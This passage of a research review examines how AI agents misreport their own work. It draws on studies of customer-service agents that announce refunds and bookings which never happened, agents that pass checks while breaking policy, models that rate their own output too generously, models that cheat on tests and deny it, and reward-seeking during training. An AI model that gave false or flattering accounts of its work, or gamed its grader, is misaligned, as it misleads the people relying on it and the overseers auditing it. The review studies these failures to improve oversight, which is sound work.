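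After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to prevent this in later models by giving them impossible tasks in training and rewarding them for admitting failure. Yet Smyth and colleagues point out that the three GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Perhaps the training did not generalize to tasks that are possible but long.

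OpenAI's newer system cards have sections on whether its models deceive users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception in coding and a case with a broken search tool, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

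## Customer-service agents that announce success when the task has failed

Most public service work is more like refunding a ticket or changing an address than reviewing code. A customer-service agent talks to a customer, applies a written policy and changes a record. It can overstate what it has done, as coding agents do when they report on the files they review, but a member of the public hears its claim and may act on it.

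In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what he calls false success, in which an agent says a task is done when the record shows that it is not. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated their reservation and sent $686 to their card, but the database contains no such refund.

### Comparing the last message with the database

The conversations come from τ²-bench, a public test with airline, retail and telecom tasks. A language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The scoring compares the database at the end of the conversation with the database as it should be, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains for the original version, τ-bench. An agent therefore can't pass this check by claiming to have done the work. Some tasks also require the agent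 to tell the customer a particular fact.

Advani collected 9,876 conversations by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents had failed in 1,730 of them. A simple program searched the agent's last message in each failed conversation for claims of completion (words such as "successfully" or "has been") and admissions of failure ("unable to" or a transfer to a human). Messages with only claims were labelled false successes, those with only admissions honest failures, and those with both or neither ambiguous. Human checkers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

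The last three columns of the table are shares of the failures.

| Type of task | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In airline and retail tasks, agents falsely announced success in about one conversation in ten. The share of failures announced as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

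These percentages are less exact than they look. If an agent cancels the wrong order and writes "your order has been cancelled", the program records a false success, although the sentence is true. The test's verdicts are sometimes wrong too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 112 retail conversations by another model, and the experts disagreed with 11 verdicts. In eight of these, the agent did the job but the test failed it. One customer asked for the total cost of their flights, excluding the ones they were cancelling. The agent correctly answered $708, but the test failed it because the expected answer of $1,628 included the cancelled flights.

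Eight out of 112 is about 7%, and agents failed 22% of the retail conversations in Advani's data. If the test was wrong equally often there, almost a third of those failures were really successes, and some of the announcements counted as false were true.

### How 85% becomes 92%

Suppose a public agency uses an agent to handle 10,000 requests a month, such as refunds and changes of address. The agent handles 85% of them correctly, reports every real success, and reports 47% of its failures as successes, as in the retail tasks.

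The agent then has 8,500 real successes and 1,500 failures. It reports 705 of the failures as successes and reports the other 795 correctly. Its monthly report shows 9,205 successes, a rate of 92%, but 705 of them (7.7%) are false.

If a is the true success rate and f is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, then:

Reported success rate = a + f(1 − a)

False share of reported successes = f(1 − a) / (a + f(1 − a))

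The next table keeps the true success rate at 85% and changes only f, using rates that Advani measured.

| Failures reported as successes | Reported success rate | Reported successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (telecom tasks) | 85% | 0.5% |
| 13% (GPT-5.2) | 87% | 2.2% |
| 47% (retail tasks) | 92% | 7.7% |
| 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) | 97% | 12.2% |

All four agents do equally good work, so an agency that chose among them by reported success would pick the least honest.

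The reported rate also understates changes, even if the agent's honesty stays the same. If the true success rate fell from 85% to 75%, the reported rate would fall only from 92% to 87%, because the agent would report 47% of the additional failures as successes too.

The 705 people to whom the agent falsely reported success are waiting for a refund or a letter that will never come. They are worse off than the 795 to whom it admitted failure, who know that they have to try again. The error can also spread to other records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a booking agent that clicked a "Pay" button, claimed to see a confirmation that had never appeared, and then created calendar entries for a reservation whose details it had never seen.

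The agency cannot work out f from the agent's report. A reported success rate of 92% could come from an agent that succeeds 92% of the time and reports every outcome accurately, or from one that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 60% of its failures as successes. To tell them apart, someone has to compare a sample of the reported successes with the records.

### Whether a second party's check helps

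In the test's telecom tasks, some of the required actions use tools that only the customer has, which *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes as "dual control". In a troubleshooting task, for example, the customer may have to change a setting on their phone, and can then see whether the phone works. The agent has less opportunity to announce a false success because the customer can reply that nothing has changed.

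This may explain why only 3% of telecom failures were false successes, but there are other possible explanations. Telecom was the only dual-control domain, with just 15 false successes, and fixing a phone differs from issuing a refund in many other ways. The program's search phrases also suit refunds and bookings better, so it could have missed claims such as "your data should work now". Missed claims can't account for the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom message were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half of the airline and retail figures. Advani treats the effect of dual control as a hypothesis for others to test.

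Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*. They asked agents running on seven models to copy a file to another storage site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program, which the agents could not influence, checked the file's size at the destination every three seconds until a 30-second deadline.

In 23 of 56 attempts, the file did not arrive in time, and the agents reported success in 21 of those 23. In 20 of the 21, the agent had looked at some evidence. In six of these, it could see that nothing had reached the destination and announced success anyway. In five, it took the service accepting the request as proof that the file had arrived. In four, it mistook the size of a whole folder for the size of the file, and in the remaining five the file arrived after the deadline. Telling agents the exact destination and deadline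 reduced the failures from 23 to eight, but the agents still reported success in six of those eight.

The researchers then let the separate program decide whether each attempt was complete. It withheld each report of success until it had found the file, and otherwise waited or made the agent try again. Half of these 112 attempts had an artificial delay that made the first deadline impossible to meet. The program eventually accepted 109 attempts as complete, and later checks contradicted none of them. The other three were openly marked unverified. For the two models whose costs the researchers could measure, this made running the model 5% to 17% more expensive.

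The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the later checks used the same measure as the program. A file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed both. The program's check stopped agents' false reports from counting but did not make the agents more honest, whereas the telecom customers may have discouraged agents from making such reports. Either would make an agency's success figure more accurate.

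### Why judge models miss false success

An agency without a program that can check every outcome might ask another language model to read the conversations. Advani tested five such judge models on 295 conversations, with several versions of the instructions. He measured their performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen real success a better score than a randomly chosen false success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

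The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64 when the agent's last message was missing. It scored 0.63 when given the full task description, including the actions the agent should have taken.

The judges seem to have relied on confident language. Their AUROC for telling false successes from honest failures was between 0.18 and 0.30, far worse than guessing. The task had failed in both kinds of conversation, but the judges were more likely to fail the agent that admitted it. A judge like this would reward an agent for falsely claiming success. But confident endings can't be the whole problem, since the best judge remained weak without them.

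Simple trained classifiers did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. They count words and word pairs and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. Wording also determined the labels, which gave them some advantage, although one classifier did almost as well without the last message. They do not verify anything, and they depend on the service's vocabulary. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.7, so a public agency would need to label some of its own cases before using one.

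Advani also reports that reading the most suspicious tenth of conversations would reveal 72% of false successes if the classifier chose them, but only 13% if the best judge did. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The accompanying precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the conversations used to test the classifier and nearly half of those used to test the judge. When nearly half of all conversations are false successes, a tenth of the conversations can contain at most about a fifth of them. The difference in AUROC is better evidence for the classifiers because it doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes.

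### Newer judges and newer agents

All five judges were older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. In the study's second test, AppWorld, agents marked 76% of their failures as successes, but this finding is mainly of historical interest because the agents were even older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) repeated the exercise at Amazon on τ²-bench with more recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It measured how well a judge separates all successes from all failures, a slightly different task. One judge saw the goal and the agent's tool calls, scored whether the agent had resolved the problem, and reached 0.73. Another saw only the conversation, scored how satisfying it felt, and reached 0.49. The judges differed in both the evidence they saw and the question they answered, so either could explain the gap. Even with the better judge, 20% of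 the conversations it accepted had failed.

People did no better from the conversation alone. Three human raters found 40 of 150 conversations satisfying, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%). That is almost exactly the failure rate among all 150, so their satisfaction provided no information about success. One version of the agent, which the researchers deliberately cut off after six steps, completed no tasks but got the second-highest satisfaction rating of 12 versions. The raters were reading other people's conversations, and real customers may notice later that a refund has not arrived, but a survey at the end of the call would be too early to record that.

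A newer judge can also be too strict. Orzechowski and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read the records of their file-copying attempts. It accepted none of the 23 that missed the deadline, but it did not accept 20 of the 33 that succeeded. An agency using it would have sent staff to investigate many completed cases.

Agents still announce success too early. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. All 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement. In three of these reports, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed it on something other than its own work.

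*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 in two simulated banks. In one task, the agent had to repay a truck loan and arrange for the bank to give up its claim on the vehicle. One agent told the customer that the claim "has been released" when it had only asked a colleague to release it. Across the four models, 10 of 32 attempts failed the check on this part of the task, though GPT-6.1 Sol passed every time.

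### Corrupt success

So far, the database has been the standard for judging what the agent says. But an agent can break the rules and still leave the database exactly as it should be. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*.

GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. GPT-5, acting as judge, then read each conversation alongside the policy and checked whether the agent had obeyed the policy, described it correctly, done what it said it did, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. If an agent completed the task but failed any of these six checks, the run counted as a corrupt success.

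| Model | Retail: all successes | Retail: without violations | Airline: all successes | Airline: without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, Mistral's model had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi's, but a lower one once violations were counted.

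In one case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member of the airline's loyalty scheme and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but passed the customer to a human colleague with a note describing them as a "Gold member". GPT-5 got full marks because it had looked up the account and left the database unchanged, but the colleague might well have approved compensation because of the note. Mistral's model also got full marks when it cancelled a booking for a reason the policy did not allow, and when it charged a customer $209 after agreeing on $69.

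Advani's results raise doubts about relying on a judge model, but the judge here had to compare what the agent said with a written policy and the data on file, which may be easier than noticing a missing refund. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. This supports the violations that the judge found, but it doesn't show how many it missed. The method also treats all violations alike, so an incomplete explanation of the fare rules counts as much as an overcharge. In a few cases, the simulated customer ended the conversation while confirming a booking, so the agent had no chance to make it.

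Newer models break rules too. In nine of Rupawalla's tasks, agents needed a colleague's approval before moving money. They broke this rule in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they moved money. In 31 cases they had no approval, and in the other ten they moved more or less than the approved amount. Grok 4.7 committed none of the breaches. In the truck loan task, the customer wanted to keep some of the money for wages but hadn't said how much. An agent that guessed the right amount, $6,000, would have produced the correct balance without authorization, which the test counts as a failure.

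A shop loses some money when its agent bends the returns policy, but in a benefits office the rules on eligibility, evidence and notice are the policy, and breaking them can deprive people of their rights even when the payment is correct. Suppose an agent rightly refuses a claim for housing support but wrongly tells the applicant that they cannot appeal. The database shows a correct refusal, so an auditor who checks only the database will count it as a success. The auditor also needs to compare what the agent told the applicant with the law.

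Automatic checks can also miss a false claim of success. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips without permission and the system refused. One agent apologised and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both received full reward because the grading program checked only the final state.

Corrupt successes would make the 92% in the worked example even more misleading. The lowest rate that Cao and colleagues found was 27%. If that share of the 8,500 correct results involved a violation, the agent would have handled only 6,205 of the 10,000 requests, or 62%, both correctly and by the rules. This figure is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different studies and models. An agency that compared every reported success with its database would miss these violations and still arrive at 85%.

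## Models that judge their own work

An agency that wants an easy check may ask the AI agent that made a decision whether it was correct, which takes one more message in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models are often more lenient when asked this way than when they see the same action in a new conversation.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Self-preference, which researchers have debated for longer, is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output over equally good output from others.

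### The same action, rated in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from itself. Khullar and colleagues used this structure to vary who appeared to have taken an action. In the baseline, the user presented the action in a new conversation for the model to assess. In the "same turn" version, the model acted and rated its action in a single reply. In the "previous turn" version, the action was in the model's last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

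The clearest result concerns whether code works, because software tests can settle the question. A model wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software problems and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale. Its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.89 in the same turn as the patch, and 0.92 in the next turn. This means that, given one working and one broken patch, the model ranked them wrongly about once in 100 times in a new conversation, but 11 or 8 times in 100 when it appeared to be the author. When it appeared to be the author, its ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

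The paper is inconsistent about which model this was. A chart caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code, but the main text names Claude Sonnet 4. The caption is probably right, since it lists Sonnet 4 separately as an outside judge of GPT-5's code. Either way, the three figures are for one model, not an average of ten.

The effect on approvals could be larger. Khullar and colleagues planted misleading instructions in project files, kept the cases in which a model had followed them and written insecure code, and asked whether the model would approve the change. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite reversal, with a high rating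 only when the leak appeared as its own action, was five to ten times rarer.

Average ratings of the insecure code hardly changed whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. They typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either, at least for Claude Sonnet 4, the model on which the researchers varied reasoning length.

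### Why tests on other models' work miss the bias

In the coding tasks, the bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC for rating GPT-5's patches stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Sonnet's own. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own work, but don't know how.

This makes the bias easy to overlook. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent can review its own code. The developer collects 500 patches from various sources, with known results, and has the agent rate them. The ratings separate good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, so the developer decides to block anything rated below 6. In use, however, the agent rates patches it has just written. Some broken patches that would have scored 5 now score 7 and go through. The developer could not have predicted this from the test.

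Moving the action to a new conversation removes the cue that the model took it, and the 0.99 baseline shows how well the model can judge without that cue. This is simple but uses a little more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse text the system has already processed.

The experiment has limits. The conversations were short, whereas a benefits agent might work through hundreds of steps, and newer models have since replaced those tested. In some simulated computer tasks, the bias also appeared for actions the model had not produced.

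Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same thing in six open-weight models. They placed each possible answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn also brought confidence closer to actual accuracy, but three of every four answers were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have done this.

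An earlier test, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), examined whether models correct errors and not only whether they notice them. Models often failed to correct an error in their own output, although they could correct the same error when someone else presented it. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. Models corrected more of their own errors when the researchers inserted a word that signals second thoughts, so they already had the ability to correct them.

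### What a fresh conversation leaves unsolved

Grading the work in a new conversation removes the signs that the model produced it but doesn't change the model's knowledge, so a fresh copy of the housing agent would probably still misread the rule on irregular earnings.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested on a small scale whether a model reviews its own work better in a fresh conversation. Song planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the same model review them. It found 27% of the errors in a fresh conversation and 28% in the original one. The fresh review raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, which found 23% of the errors and raised more false alarms.

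This shows that a fresh reviewer can miss nearly three-quarters of the errors in a document. The planted errors were not the model's own, so the finding doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, whose results suggest that the bias is weaker for work the model didn't produce.

Song's experiment also had a self-reporting problem. The AI session that ran the reviews wrote up their results and did not keep the raw output. In one run, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files, so Song could not confirm that they came from a real review and excluded the run. With that run included, the fresh review would have looked significantly better than a single review in the original conversation, as the first version of the paper had reported.

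### The dispute over self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model recognised its own news summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. But a model may prefer its own summaries because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers, such as mathematics and code, to separate justified preferences from cases in which a model preferred its own wrong answer.

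*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this isn't enough. If a model got a question wrong, the question was probably hard for it, so it may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. A judge that guesses at random will pick its own wrong answer half the time, and the earlier method would count all of those choices as self-preference.

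Their baseline replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

Excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer over the better one) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer over the same better one)

Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers 34% of the time. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B slightly favoured other models' wrong answers, picking them 36% of the time and its own 31% of the time.

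Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, using 16 models. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The table compares a set of mathematics problems (MATH500) with a multiple-choice test covering many subjects (MMLU). The averages are simple means across 11 models.

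| Test | Judge picks its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Models with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 39% | 2 points | 2 of 11 |
| MMLU | 49% | 7 points | 7 of 11 |

The effect almost disappears on MATH500. Some of the better models got only 20 to 30 problems wrong, which makes a real preference hard to detect, but the average excess is also small. Roytburg and colleagues are unsure why more of the effect remains on MMLU, and suggest that models may be more likely to accept arguments written in their own style.

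The result reverses on the news summaries from the 2024 study. GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries a little under half the time, but it picked other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

One objection is that a judge could reasonably prefer its own near miss to another model's nonsense. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and then using answers from models of similar ability, and got consistent results.

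Some self-preference remains after accounting for their finding, and it tends to be greater in larger models. Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23 points on MMLU. The finding also doesn't affect the evidence for self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same action, so a difference in quality can't explain the difference in ratings. And a judge that picks wrong answers 40% to 50% of the time on hard questions is a poor grader whatever the reason. For an agency, the reason matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A different judge of the same ability could correct for self-preference, but it would probably be just as unsure about the hard cases.

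### Models that favour others

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with answers of equal quality instead of wrong ones. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers that 20 models gave to 100 everyday requests. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each model then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

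Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no clear preference. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat, at 31 points in its own favour, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 23 points against. Large biases in opposite directions largely cancel out, so the average across all 20 is less than two points, which is consistent with the small average that Roytburg and colleagues found on MATH500. An agency therefore can't assume that a model grades itself too generously, and has to measure the bias of the particular model it uses.

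Choosing a strong model is not a reliable solution either, because neither the quality of a model's answers nor its skill at spotting clearly better ones predicted fairness. This finding differs from that of Roytburg and colleagues, who found that larger models tended to be more biased.

The weak point is the definition of equal quality, which relies on two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini, that agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.66). Human experts who sorted cases chosen to be difficult agreed with the automatic method about 80% of the time. If both judges undervalue something that Claude's answers do well or badly, their error would look like Claude's bias in the results.

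*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices without knowing whose they were. Seven gave their own choices higher average scores. This preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that mostly used two neighbouring scores on each criterion.

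Labels did affect the scores. Choices labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9 out of 7, and those labelled as another language model's averaged 4.5, regardless of who had actually made them. Relative to the scale, this gap is about as large as the half-point differences that Khullar and colleagues considered minor. They found that stated authorship hardly matters, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies may have found a similar small effect and described it differently.

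The newest evidence again shows self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own almost three places higher, and Claude Opus 5 about one. The result was similar when the researchers also counted answers from the same developer's other model as a model's own. Showing the names reduced the preference by 0.09 places, so hiding them does not prevent it.

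Because all the judges ranked the same answers, a model cannot appear biased just by writing well. But the doctors' review is not complete, so the study cannot establish whether the model or its rivals ranked an answer correctly. A model whose standard for a good answer includes citing sources will write answers that cite sources and rank such answers highly. It would then be favoring a kind of answer rather than its own work, and that preference may be sound. The effect on a self-grade is the same, though, because the agent uses its own standard for a good decision both to do the work and to grade it.

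### Whether models know when they are wrong

The best argument for self-evaluation is that a model may have information about its own mistakes that nobody else has. Researchers test this by asking models how confident they are. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A badly calibrated model can still be useful if it is less confident when it is wrong. If an agent reports 95% confidence in its good decisions and 85% in its bad ones, both numbers may be far too high, but an auditor could still use them to decide which decisions to check first.

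Some results are encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored how well their stated confidence matched the results. Two models did better than the human tester, and more reasoning generally helped. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so an agency can't infer one quality from the other.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimated its chance of solving each one, including only those it put at 50% or higher. Of the 87 problems in the main analysis, it expected to solve 62% and solved 10% (nine problems). Its predictions would have scored better for accuracy if it had answered "50%" every time.

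The model's estimates were still informative. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success and five of the other 70, so its success rate was about three times as high in the first group. The AUROC was 0.71. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes. The model's choice of problems also probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because a list of the problems it rated highest will include many that it overrated. The estimates were forecasts, so an agency could use them to assign work but not to grade it.

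Evidence about finished work is less favourable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A fresh copy of the same model then read each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a variation, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs before estimating.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | Estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC | AUROC after looking for bugs |
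|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The reviewers were far too optimistic and could barely tell good patches from bad ones. Each model did slightly better when it estimated its chances before any patch existed, but the differences were not significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reading a plausible patch raises the reviewer's confidence. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the reviewer read a patch that then failed.

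The models were also overconfident about each other's work, so self-preference can't explain this. In a smaller test, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were well above the true success rates.

Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99, while Kaddour and colleagues measured only 0.51 to 0.58, although in both experiments a model judged code in a fresh conversation. The most likely reason is that judging was harder in the second experiment. Its tasks were more difficult, with a typical solution changing about 100 lines in four files, and the reviewers could not run the code. A fresh conversation restores a model's judgement only on tasks that the model is able to judge well.

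Agents seem to judge their work better if they can see its results. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on carrying out tasks in an environment and assessing their own progress. Unlike the code reviewers, all eight judged the outcome more accurately afterwards than they had predicted it. They still generally overestimated how much they had completed, and they also became more confident. A housing agent is closer to the code reviewers, because it doesn't see whether a tenant received the right amount.

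Models also differ in how well their stated confidence indicates whether they are right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents from six companies on questions whose evidence was hard to find. The agents stated at least 80% confidence in 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%), though this share falls to about half under a different scoring method. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so its scores are of little use for ranking them, while Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a small model running on users' own devices that reported about 99% confidence whether it was right or wrong. Its confidence was slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47).

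Overconfidence by itself is fairly easy to correct if someone has checked enough past cases. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical adjustment made the average estimates match the results almost exactly, and worked much better than telling the model to look for bugs. But the adjustment needs true results from outside the model, and it cannot make a model better at telling its good work from its bad.

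For the housing agency, this suggests using the agent's confidence to decide which claims people should check. Suppose the agent is unsure about all 150 of its slips, but is as sure of the 450 claims in which it misread the earnings rule as it is of its correct decisions. If caseworkers check the 2,000 claims it is least sure of, they will find the 150 slips and about 85 of the misread claims. That is 235 errors, almost twice the 120 they could expect from a random 2,000. All 365 errors they miss would come from the misread rule. The agency couldn't use these checks to estimate the agent's accuracy, because 12% of the checked claims would be wrong, compared with 6% of all claims.

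## Whether an AI system gains from a good grade

An agent can misread a rule or overrate its own patches without standing to gain anything. A more serious charge against self-grading is that the agent has a conflict of interest, like a claims manager whose bonus depends on the accuracy rate they report. The argument has three premises:

1. The reporter gains from a good report.
2. The reporter can influence the report.
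3. The reader cannot check it.

If all three hold, the reader should discount the report even without evidence that anyone lied. For the same reason, a judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, however honest the judge is.

An agent that writes its own monthly report can influence it, since it chooses the wording and often decides which cases count. Asking the agent whether it has done so may not help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

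An agency that uses AI can partly choose whether to leave an "audit hole" like England's or let the reader check the AI's grade. No minister can reread 10,000 files a month. Even evaluators at NIST, the American standards institute, found it infeasible to search every record of their AI tests for cheating by hand, so they used language models to help. But a minister could pay caseworkers to redecide a few hundred randomly chosen claims.

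The claim that the agent gains from a good grade is the hardest to defend. The housing agent has no salary or career, and its model's parameters normally stay the same until the developer trains it again, so reporting 98.5% leaves it no better off than reporting 94%. Taken literally, the claim is false for most agents in use. If they have anything like an interest in a good grade, it must come from their training.

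### How training can stand in for a motive

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a person or another model. If the grader has access only to a report of the work, and not the work itself, training favours reports that look successful.

Suppose an agent claims in 40% of its practice reports that it checked every file, whether or not it did. The grader approves 80% of these reports and 50% of the others, which are more cautious. If each kind of report becomes more common in proportion to its approval rate, the share of reports with this claim rises to 52% after one round and 81% after four. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want approval and has no concept of a grader.

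*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For this example, its simplest form is:

Change in share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

The covariance (Cov) measures how strongly the trait and the reward go together. Here it is 0.072, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.62 gives the increase of about 12 percentage points. In the paper's simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but traits that tended to accompany good actions spread too. An agent could therefore pick up a confident tone because confident reports usually came with good work, even if the grader ignored tone.

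The reward can also bias a model towards reporting problems. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying behaviour they had planted. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared pairs of investigations and some of the investigated models had no hidden behaviour.

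*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a small model graded each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and was trained with that grade as the reward. The 60 runs developed in very different directions, and one outcome was a model that wrote praise for itself into its answers, including "a full Band 10/10". If a vendor trained the next version of the housing agent on the agent's own accuracy grades, it would create a similar loop, and the agent would gain from a good grade in a fairly literal sense.

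### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

None of this requires a model to think about its grader, but reward-seeking does. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. This differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could fake its way through a software test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking even though it behaves exactly as intended.

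Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to do the task well and one that aims to get a good grade behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

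They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers calculated:

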